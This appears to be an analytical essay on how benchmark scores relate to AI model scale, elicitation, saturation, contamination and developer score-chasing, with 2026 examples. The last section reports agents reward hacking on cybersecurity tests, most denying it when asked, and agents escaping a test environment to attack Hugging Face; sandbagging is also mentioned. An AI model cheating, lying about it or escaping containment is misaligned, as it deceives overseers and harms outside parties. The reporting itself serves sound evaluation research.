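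Claude Opus 4.7 is a useful comparison for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic released it only nine days after announcing Mythos Preview and the two reportedly differ in size. Opus 4.7 scored only one point above the old AECI trend, almost five points below Mythos Preview. At the rates for Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.5, three or four times the compute would add about five points. If size explains the whole gap, Mythos Preview is a worthwhile improvement that fits the old relationship between compute and score. But Anthropic may also have given Mythos Preview more reinforcement learning or better data, in which case size contributed less.

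### Whether the cybersecurity gain was real

An average over many abilities can hide a jump in one, and estimates of the jump in cybersecurity differ widely. *How good is Mythos?* pooled the public cybersecurity tests available in May 2026 and put Mythos Preview less than a month ahead of trend, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 slightly further ahead. A month later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead.

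Most of the difference arises because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while the version that Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger. The April version succeeded in three of ten attempts at a simulated attack on Cooling Tower, a network built by the UK's AI Security Institute, where every other model had failed every time.

Several of the early tests were also too easy to distinguish the best models. On CyberGym, where a model must write code that triggers a known flaw, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. *How good is Mythos?* treats this small gap as the strongest evidence against a large jump. However, Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated because of unclear instructions, and the gap was wider on two newer, harder benchmarks.

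These tests mostly measure how well a model can exploit a flaw that someone has already described. The evidence for gains in finding unknown flaws, which is a separate ability, is much weaker. Twenty-one large organizations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April 2026 than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for them, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, heavily checked software that moves data between computers, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it worked better than earlier tools.

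The gain in building exploits was real, but it is weak evidence about the value of a larger training run, because the early and April versions probably share one pretrained model. If they do, later training turned a model on par with GPT-5.5 into one several months ahead of it.

### The record to November 2026

The best models' scores on the ECI have risen faster since reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024, after which the top score rose almost twice as fast. Since September 2024, the top score among reasoning models has risen about 14 points a year, compared with 6 among other models. GPT-4.5 falls almost exactly on the slower trend.

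Progress in late 2026 was faster still. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, while the earlier trend of 14 points a year, extended from GPT-5, gives about 168 for that month. That put the model five or six months ahead of the trend and made the average rate since GPT-5 19 points a year. Part of the difference could come from changes in how Epoch AI fits the index, which have previously shifted top models' scores by a few points. Even so, the scores show no apparent plateau.

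This does not show that larger training runs in particular still bring large gains. Anthropic has not said how much compute it used to train Fable 5.2, so nobody outside the company can plot the model's ability against compute. The top score could rise even if larger runs brought only small gains, as long as methods improved quickly enough.

### What follows model size

Knowledge of facts seems to depend on size more than most abilities do. In the results for GPT-4.5, the small reasoning model o3-mini did best on programming but by far the worst on factual questions, where GPT-4.5 gave the fewest wrong answers. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to work through a problem, but reasoning cannot recover an obscure date that the model never stored. Larger models have more parameters in which to store facts.

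A model can lower its SimpleQA error rate either by answering more questions correctly or by declining to answer more often. AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures these separately. It has 6,000 difficult factual questions, and a model may decline to answer. Accuracy is the share of all questions the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of declining. A combined index adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives zero for declining.

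Suppose one model knows 50% of the answers and guesses wrong on 59% of the rest. Its index is 50 − 29.5 = 20.5. A model that knows only 40% but guesses wrong on just 4% of the rest has an index of 40 − 2.4 = 37.6, so it scores much higher despite knowing less.

Artificial Analysis has found that accuracy tends to rise with model size, while the hallucination rate does not follow it. The firm can check this only on models whose developers publish their size. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed Claude Fable 5's high score to leading accuracy and not to a low hallucination rate, which is what one would expect from a very large model. Among the leading models of late 2026, the firm measured these hallucination rates:

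| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

All four come from companies with enormous computing budgets, so a shortage of compute can't explain a fifteenfold difference. Developers decide in post-training how much to reward a model for declining to answer. Marcus cited hallucinations as evidence that scaling had failed, but larger models do reduce one of the problems behind them, missing knowledge. Size alone does not fix the other, which is guessing instead of declining.

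### Compute, better methods and AI help

Newer models usually have more compute, better algorithms, cleaner data and more post-training all at once, which makes the effect of compute hard to isolate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) partly separates it by comparing models within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and within Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, where the training recipe stayed fixed. It measures each model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes about half the time. The horizon rose with training compute in a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales, and both families fell on the same line.

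The paper also estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given horizon by a factor of about 3.5 each year. That is a factor of 12 over the two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, about as large as the increase in compute. GPT-4.5 may have missed many of those improvements, since its training data ended in October 2023. If it did benefit from any of them, the tenfold increase in compute accounts for less than the full 11-point gain.

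Since late 2025, AI itself has become another possible cause, because developers use their models to do research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated this inside Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that AECI scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR judged overall that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

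Mythos Preview could still be a very large model. If Anthropic's training runs had been growing at a steady rate, a larger run would only continue that trend and wouldn't explain why progress sped up.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains what the finding implies about methods in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra treats ability as depending on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Suppose compute keeps growing at its usual rate. If compute and methods normally contribute equally to the growth of effective compute, methods must improve three times as fast as usual to double the overall pace of progress. If methods normally contribute two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

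METR's result is also evidence against a prediction in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In that paper's model, progress in algorithms depends on compute for experiments, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. If progress at Anthropic doubled without faster growth in training compute, either compute for experiments grew faster or AI researchers have made progress in algorithms less dependent on it. The paper notes that its assumption is contestable for this reason.

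The estimated acceleration of 1.9 is uncertain. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that other assumptions about the difficulty of benchmark tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most fit the data about equally well. METR's own team was not unanimous. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

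The apparent rate of progress also depends on which models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single step up at Mythos and no change in the rate of progress afterward. The unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more plausible, but outsiders can't test them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

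### Measuring the effect of size

Developers could separate these causes with experiments they already run in part. They could pretrain several sizes of model on the same data, give each the same post-training, and publish the scores with the compute used at each stage. That would show how much increasing model size helps under current methods. The Llama families came close to this, but only up to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, far below the largest runs of 2026.

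To measure the gains from better methods, a developer could train small models with last year's recipe and this year's and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same score. Some improvements help more at large scale than at small, so the ratio from small models might not hold for the flagship model. The developer could check this by retraining one fairly large model with an old recipe, at a fraction of the flagship's cost.

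AI's contribution to research is the hardest to isolate. A laboratory could randomly assign research projects to teams using its newest model or one from a year earlier, then count how many usable improvements each group finds with the same amount of experimental compute. Measuring how quickly the teams write code would not be enough. In an informal poll, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR estimated that the models' improvement had sped up by a factor of about two.

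## The case that benchmarks understate what models can do

Some researchers argue that benchmark scores are too low because testers often mistake a poor prompt or an unsuitable harness for a lack of ability. They made this case about GPT-3 in 2020, and OpenAI made it about a set of puzzle games in 2026.

### The dispute over GPT-3

Immediately after the GPT-3 paper's release in May 2020, the blogger nostalgebraist wrote a critique titled *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*. nostalgebraist argued that GPT-3 was just a bigger GPT-2, and that everyone already knew bigger models did better. The paper's new claim was that a large model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt, but nostalgebraist found the evidence for this weak. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, one example in the prompt helped but further examples added little, and GPT-3 still trailed the best fine-tuned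 models. In nostalgebraist's own practical work, spending a few days preparing training data for the exact problem usually worked better than anything nostalgebraist could do without such data.

In the arithmetic tests, Brown and colleagues put 50 solved problems in each prompt, but nobody who can add needs 50 examples to see that the task is addition. It was also unclear, then, whether GPT-3 had learned arithmetic from its training text and used the examples only to identify the task, or was working out the rules from the examples, which would be a remarkable general ability. nostalgebraist suggested testing this with fake arithmetic, whose rules could not have appeared in the training text.

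In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern Branwen argued that readers should look at GPT-3's samples, because its scores on standard language tests gave no reason to expect what it could write. The samples included poems, jokes and a JavaScript tutorial on rotating arrays, with code that mostly worked. Branwen also thought the scores understated GPT-3's abilities, because the testers had used bad prompts and the way text was split into tokens made some tasks, especially arithmetic, needlessly hard.

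In another demonstration, from the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues told the model that to "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, and asked for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 wrote about a little sister who got excited during a game of tag and started doing "crazy farduddles". nostalgebraist found this more remarkable than most of the paper's results, and was puzzled that the team had tried it only six times. All six attempts worked. A model that succeeds 60% of the time would get six in a row about 5% of the time, so the ability was probably real, but six trials are too few to tell how reliable it was.

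Branwen had a theoretical reason to expect averages to hide important abilities. Consider the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that does not understand pronouns and chooses between "he" and "she" at random adds one bit of loss at that word (0.69 in the units used earlier). Spread over the sentence's 73 characters, that is only 0.014 bits per character, although any reader would notice the mistake. Calling someone dead ten sentences after calling them alive raises the average by far less. A model can therefore go from writing nonsense to making sense with only a tiny improvement in average loss.

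Branwen's *GPT-3 Creative Writing*, a companion collection of samples, states that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. A model has an ability if it gives a good answer that it could not have copied or guessed, but a bad answer shows only that the prompt and settings used did not bring the ability out.

The principle held on Word in Context, the test on which GPT-3 had done no better than guessing. nostalgebraist had cited it as a case where GPT-3 seemed unlikely to catch up with fine-tuned models. A reader replied that Matt Brockman had closed half the gap with better prompts and no fine-tuning. nostalgebraist acknowledged that people were getting much better results by working on their prompts, which the original paper had barely tried, but later still endorsed most of the critique.

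nostalgebraist also had a good answer to the general argument. Any technique might be secretly useful in a way its paper fails to convey, so an argument that relies on this possibility "proves too much". Someone who can blame every failure on the prompt can never be shown wrong. To be worth anything, a claim of hidden ability needs a particular method and a measured gain, which is what Brockman supplied.

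Branwen and nostalgebraist disagreed less than it seems, because both believed that formal tests missed real abilities. After using GPT-2 heavily, nostalgebraist had already seen it do things informally that models of its size failed at in formal tests. But Branwen took GPT-3's samples as evidence of a leap, while nostalgebraist thought that GPT-2 already had many of these abilities and that larger models were just less erratic.

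### Ways of drawing out an ability

The simplest form of elicitation is to put worked examples in the prompt. This nearly tripled GPT-3's score on WebQuestions. The examples show the model the task and the expected form of the answer without changing its parameters.

The tester can also ask the model to write out its reasoning, which is known as chain of thought. A model spends roughly the same computation on each token, so if it must answer immediately, it has to solve the whole problem before writing its first word. Writing out the steps gives it more computation and lets it use the intermediate results it has already written.

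In *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them* (2022), Suzgun, Scales and colleagues tested models on the 23 BIG-bench tasks where earlier models had not beaten the average human rater. Those earlier results came from prompts that asked only for the answer. When the examples in the prompt included reasoning, Google's PaLM beat the average rater on 10 of the 23 tasks, and OpenAI's Codex, a model trained on computer code, did so on 17.

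Written reasoning also changed the scaling curves. On several tasks, including multistep arithmetic, which Wei and colleagues had listed as flat for every model, scores had not improved as models grew. When models wrote out their reasoning, scores rose with model size. Scale had been helping all along, but the benefit showed only when models could write out their steps. The technique did little for small models, so these results don't mean that the ability was hidden in models of every size.

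Repeated sampling gives a model several attempts at each task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on SRE-Bench, where a model has to work out what a program does without seeing its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If all the tasks had been equally hard for Sol and the attempts independent, it would have solved 96% within four. Sol must have failed some tasks almost every time, and extra attempts help little with those.

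Extra attempts count as elicitation only if the system can pick out a good answer without the answer key, for example by running a program or taking the most common result. On a test with four options per question, sixteen random guesses include the right answer 99% of the time, so having a right answer among many attempts doesn't demonstrate ability.

For longer tasks, the tester can supply tools and a better harness. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that uses the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to solve ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the ARC visual puzzles. Several agents separately write programs that turn the input picture into the output picture, and test them on the puzzle's examples. Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The best submission scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, running on four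 modest graphics chips with no internet access. Frieder credits the result to many design choices together, including some further training, so the score does not show how much the harness added.

Light fine-tuning goes further than a better prompt because it changes the model. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on some multiple-choice questions made their MMLU scores start to rise at about a seventeenth of the usual training compute. But fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, so a gain from it is weaker evidence of hidden ability than a gain from a better prompt.

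A tester can also give a model more computation when it is used. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the first version of the puzzles, where GPT-4o had scored 5%. Using 172 times as much inference compute raised the preview's score to 87.5% and cut its failures roughly in half, at an enormous price. The preview had also trained on the public example puzzles, so extra computation doesn't explain all of its gain over GPT-4o.

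### Gains measured in training compute

These techniques are hard to compare, because ten points on one benchmark may mean much more than ten on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique.

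Suppose a family of models scores 25% on a benchmark at some level of compute, 50% at ten times that level and 71% at a hundred times. A technique that raises the first model's score from 25% to 50% has a compute-equivalent gain of 10. If it raises the second model's score from 50% to 71%, the gain is again 10, although the score went up by fewer points.

Davidson and colleagues did no new experiments. They estimated the gains from published results for prompting, tools, agent software, ways of choosing among answers, and fine-tuning on better data. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some were worth more than a twentyfold one. They were also cheap to develop, since fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training run. (Using the model can cost more, because some techniques make it write far more text.)

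If a tester leaves out a technique that helps as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, the model scores about the same as one trained with a tenth of the compute would score using the technique. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 11 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a technique equivalent to 5 times the compute would add about 8 points, and one equivalent to 20 times would add about 14. However, few techniques help that much across a whole index; a calculator, for example, greatly improves arithmetic but doesn't help with reading comprehension.

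The gains can't simply be multiplied together either, because two techniques may fix the same mistakes. People also publish the techniques that worked, on the benchmarks where they worked, which probably makes the typical gain look larger than it is. Even if the gains are much smaller than reported, a score published on a model's release date is provisional, because users may find a better way to run the model months later. By then, its developer may have made safety decisions based on the lower score.

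### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is the clearest recent case. A model plays simple turn-based games without being told the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players, so a model that succeeds by trying everything scores poorly.

OpenAI wrote in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) that it was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% on the benchmark. The model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, and had beaten the video game *Pokémon FireRed*.

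OpenAI looked at the recorded games and found that ARC Prize's harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began dropping the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarizes old messages instead of deleting them. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

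ARC Prize then began reporting results both ways. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. A second one, the provider adapter, also uses the developer's own features for keeping reasoning and compacting long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for OpenAI's September model, with costs rounded to the nearest $1,000:

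| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,000) | 98.4% ($19,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points to the last row, where Astra in the adapter with reasoning turned off still beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points. With reasoning off, the model should have little private reasoning to keep, so much of the gap probably comes from how the two harnesses handle the record of the game.

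Newer models continued the pattern. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's November model, scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% on the standard harness. The table below compares Faisal's standard-harness scores with the scores listed in ARC Prize's *Results*, which for Astra and Gemini are adapter scores.

| Model | Standard harness | Listed score |
|---|---|---|
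| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The choice of harness affects the models' ranking as well as their scores. Fable 5.2 leads in one column and Astra in the other. Gemini 4 Argon is 31 points behind Fable 5.2 on the standard harness but level with it in the listed scores.

The argument for using 70.3% as the measure of Astra's ability is that every model gets the same plain interface, which contains all the information needed to win. Deciding what to remember is part of the task, and ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should manage it under these conditions. If the harness does the remembering, the score partly reflects the harness.

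The argument for 100% is that OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view and sells them that way, so deleting the reasoning tests the model in a condition few users will put it in. The adapter also contains no information about the games. François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, judges harnesses on this basis. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings open to all customers. He thinks it could be unfair for developers to use different settings, but considers this acceptable if they report the settings and cost clearly.

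The 100% score is the better measure of what Astra can do. Astra achieved it using general features that a customer can switch on, and by Branwen's principle, a failure in another harness does not disprove an ability the model has already shown. Brute force is unlikely to explain the score, because at maximum effort with the adapter, the September version of Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. The standard score is still useful for comparing how well models manage with only their own notes, which matters to anyone planning to run them in simple software.

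The harness explains only part of the gain, though. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38.3% on the public games, while GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on a set that ARC Prize does not publish. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. Both comparisons show a large improvement in the model. The widely quoted jump from 7.8% to 99.9% exaggerates that improvement by mixing the two harnesses. The Next Web acknowledges that its launch coverage did this.

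Good memory can also make up for a weaker model. In Frieder's system for the games, each agent records confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files it can reread later. Using an open model, the system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, which uses different games and hardware from the Astra tests.

An ability that experts can bring out may still be hard for other people to use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants, and reports that most feedback on it has been negative. He recommends it to people who know how to get at its intelligence. He also warns of sandbagging, in which a model does worse than it could. If a model underperforms in this way during a test, no harness will correct the score. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6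 Astra*, is impressed by the September model's ability to build symbolic models of the games, but says the key question is how robust it is, which is still unknown. He expects many problems on open-ended tasks.

### Tests with no room left at the top

A test can also understate a model's ability because it is too easy. Once a model gets nearly everything right, a much better model can score only a percentage point or two higher. In the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the slope of ARC-AGI, five more points of ability raise a score of 50% to 74%, but raise a score of 97.6% only to about 99.1%. A few faulty questions could hide that smaller gain.

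GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI. OpenAI lists 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1. Judging by these percentages, the test probably has about 40 problems, in which case the next model could solve at most one more than Astra.

Mathematics has no such ceiling. When OpenAI launched Astra, it published two results on the gaps between prime numbers. Mathematicians had known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that bound to 240. Astra helped lower it to 186. It also improved part of a bound on unusually large gaps that had stood for more than 80 years.

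In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers by almost the same formula. The determinant is easy to compute even for large grids. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent must grow faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. The same month, Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

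No benchmark included these problems because nobody knew the answers. A model that could find such proofs and one that could only pass the test could both score near 100% on FrontierMath. But the proofs can't replace a benchmark score, because developers usually announce only the problems their systems solve.

Many other tests still leave room for higher scores. In the same set of results, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, 41.4% on AutomationBench, and 37.1% on GeneBench Pro, a biology test. The best models have reached the ceiling of the hardest mathematics test, so it can no longer measure them, but this gives little evidence about whether biology scores are too low.

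Testers of hacking ability have also had trouble keeping up. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that models such as Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had outgrown the older tests, which set narrow puzzles or hunts for old flaws. David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said the company's agents beat every public test within four weeks. Armadin sells AI security testing, so it has a reason to overstate the problem, but Stanford's AI Index for 2026 also warns that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". US agencies had until August 1 to set up a process for testing such models, and they can't use a test that every strong model passes to determine which one is more dangerous.

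OpenAI's results show that a test can understate the improvement from one model to the next when the newer model gets a full score. On ExploitBench, which uses known software flaws, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. Because the models might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a version from flaws found between June and August 2026, on which Sol scored 5.5% and Astra 39.0%. The older test greatly overstated how reliable both models were on new flaws. It also understated Astra's lead, since Astra's score was about 1.3 times Sol's on the older test and about seven times Sol's on the newer one.

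## The case that benchmarks overstate what models can do

The ExploitBench results also support the opposite complaint, that scores are too high. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on the new flaws, which suggests that it remembered some of the older ones, though the new flaws may also be harder. Scores are too high when a model has already seen the answers, when the model or its developer aims for the score instead of the task, or when the test measures something other than the ability it is named for. Even an accurate score misleads people who apply it to kinds of work that nobody tested.

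### Leaked questions

Developers train models on huge amounts of public text, which can include a benchmark's questions and answers. A model that has seen a question may repeat the answer from memory, and that earns the same mark as working it out. Suppose a fifth of a test has leaked and a model gets 95% of the leaked questions right:

| Success rate on unseen questions | Score on the leaked test | Gain from the leak |
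|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | 15 points |
| 40% | 51% | 11 points |
| 60% | 67% | 7 points |
| 90% | 91% | 1 point |

None of these models has become better at new questions. The leak raises weak models' scores most, so it also makes weak and strong models look closer in ability than they are.

Researchers can detect contamination by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty, keeping them private, and comparing each model's scores on the old and new sets. In 2024 a team at the data company Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its new set, GSM1k, had more than a thousand problems. The team checked that people solved them about as often as the originals, because even a slightly harder set would lower scores without any contamination. Several model families did worse on the new problems, by up to 8 percentage points, and models that were more likely to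 reproduce GSM8K's text tended to drop further. The strongest models of the time showed little or no drop.

Sorting existing questions by their similarity to the training data takes less work than writing new ones. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. The study found a gap of 32 to 62.5% between performance on the problems most like the training data and those least like it. Some of that gap is probably legitimate, because problems that resemble a lot of training text tend to be common ones, and a model should do better on the kinds of problems it has trained on most. LiveCodeBench instead records each problem's publication date, so testers can use only problems newer than a model's training data.

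### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, from 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a real bug report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. The change must then pass all of the hidden tests, which check that it fixes the bug and breaks nothing else.

Many of the original SWE-bench problems were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers assigned to each, and kept 500. OpenAI released these in August 2024, and *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) calls them a "human-validated subset". Developers soon treated the score on this subset as the standard measure of progress in AI programming.

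By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's engineers audited 138 problems that the o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

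The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. For a problem in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The problem description doesn't include that name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that were not in the description. One problem in the mathematics library SymPy came from a change that fixed three bugs, and the tests cover all three even though the description covers only one.

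On their own, these faults lower scores. They affected about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, so if nobody could honestly solve any of them, the highest honest score would be about 84%. But leakage gives some models an advantage on these problems, because a model that has memorized the original fix can meet the unstated requirements. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter anyway, along with a correct guess that it dated from about version 4.1. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had risen in six months. Earlier models may have solved some of them too, so this does not prove that memorization explains the whole gain.

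To look for leaks more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced some of the material. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash Preview produced details of the description and the fix word for word. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from inside the code. GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them in its questions, so another model checked the strongest cases for this. The results show that each model had been exposed to some of the problems, but OpenAI did not publish how many.

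OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026 and recommended a harder test, SWE-Bench Pro. The Decoder saw a possible strategic motive, since a leaked benchmark can make rivals look better, especially those with open models. That may be so, but OpenAI's evidence also counted against its own model.

The best score on the 731 public problems in SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this test too, as its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains. Software engineers judged 249 of the problems broken, while a review by AI agents under human supervision found 200. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the test five months after making it.

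The best model's score of 80.3% on this benchmark means it passed 587 problems, but the engineers counted only 482 as sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some broken problems had tests so loose that an incomplete fix could pass. This was the fault the engineers chose most often for about 69 problems. To pass the others, a model had to correctly guess or remember what the tests required. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.7 both mentioned signs of memorization in notes to their SWE-Bench Pro scores.

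Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail. It would include what reviewers found, the tests' unstated requirements, what the developers did to limit leaks, and a second score on the cleaner problems. OpenAI did not publish which problems it judged broken, so outsiders can't calculate that second score for SWE-Bench Pro.

### Aiming at the score

A developer can also raise a model's score without leaked questions by training it on the benchmark's format, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed for MMLU and GSM8K. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares this to teaching a high school student to the SAT.

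Developers can also test many times and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a site that rates models by having people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. Selecting the highest rating inflates it even if all the versions are equally good. If 27 equally good models each get a rating with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 20 points too high.

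Launch announcements give developers even more freedom, because developers choose the tests, the settings and the rivals' figures. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compared the tables that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published in one week of September 2026. The four new models scored between 67.4% and 75.4% on DeepSWE, a programming test, but the scores are not directly comparable. Each company ran its own model in its own way and copied at least some of the other figures from public leaderboards or competitors' announcements. A company may test its new model with the newest harness, the highest reasoning setting and a long search for good settings, while listing older results for its rivals.

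Some figures for the same model on the same test were far apart:

| Test | Model | Anthropic's figure | Meta's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench | Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

Meta reported much higher AutomationBench scores for its rivals than Anthropic did, so Meta was not simply making competitors look bad. Marie suspects the two companies' results differ because of the test version, harness, tools, budget or scoring. A 23-point difference from such causes is larger than most of the gaps between leading models in these tables.

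Outsiders cannot check a company's results on its internal benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal Expert-SWE benchmark, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI gave no scores for other companies' models and did not describe the problems.

### Agents that cheat

A model working as an agent can sometimes get full marks without doing the task, by finding the answer file, altering the scoring program or looking up a published solution. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and caught all five cheating, and that most would not admit it when asked. Also in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging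 Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for a way to cheat on the test.

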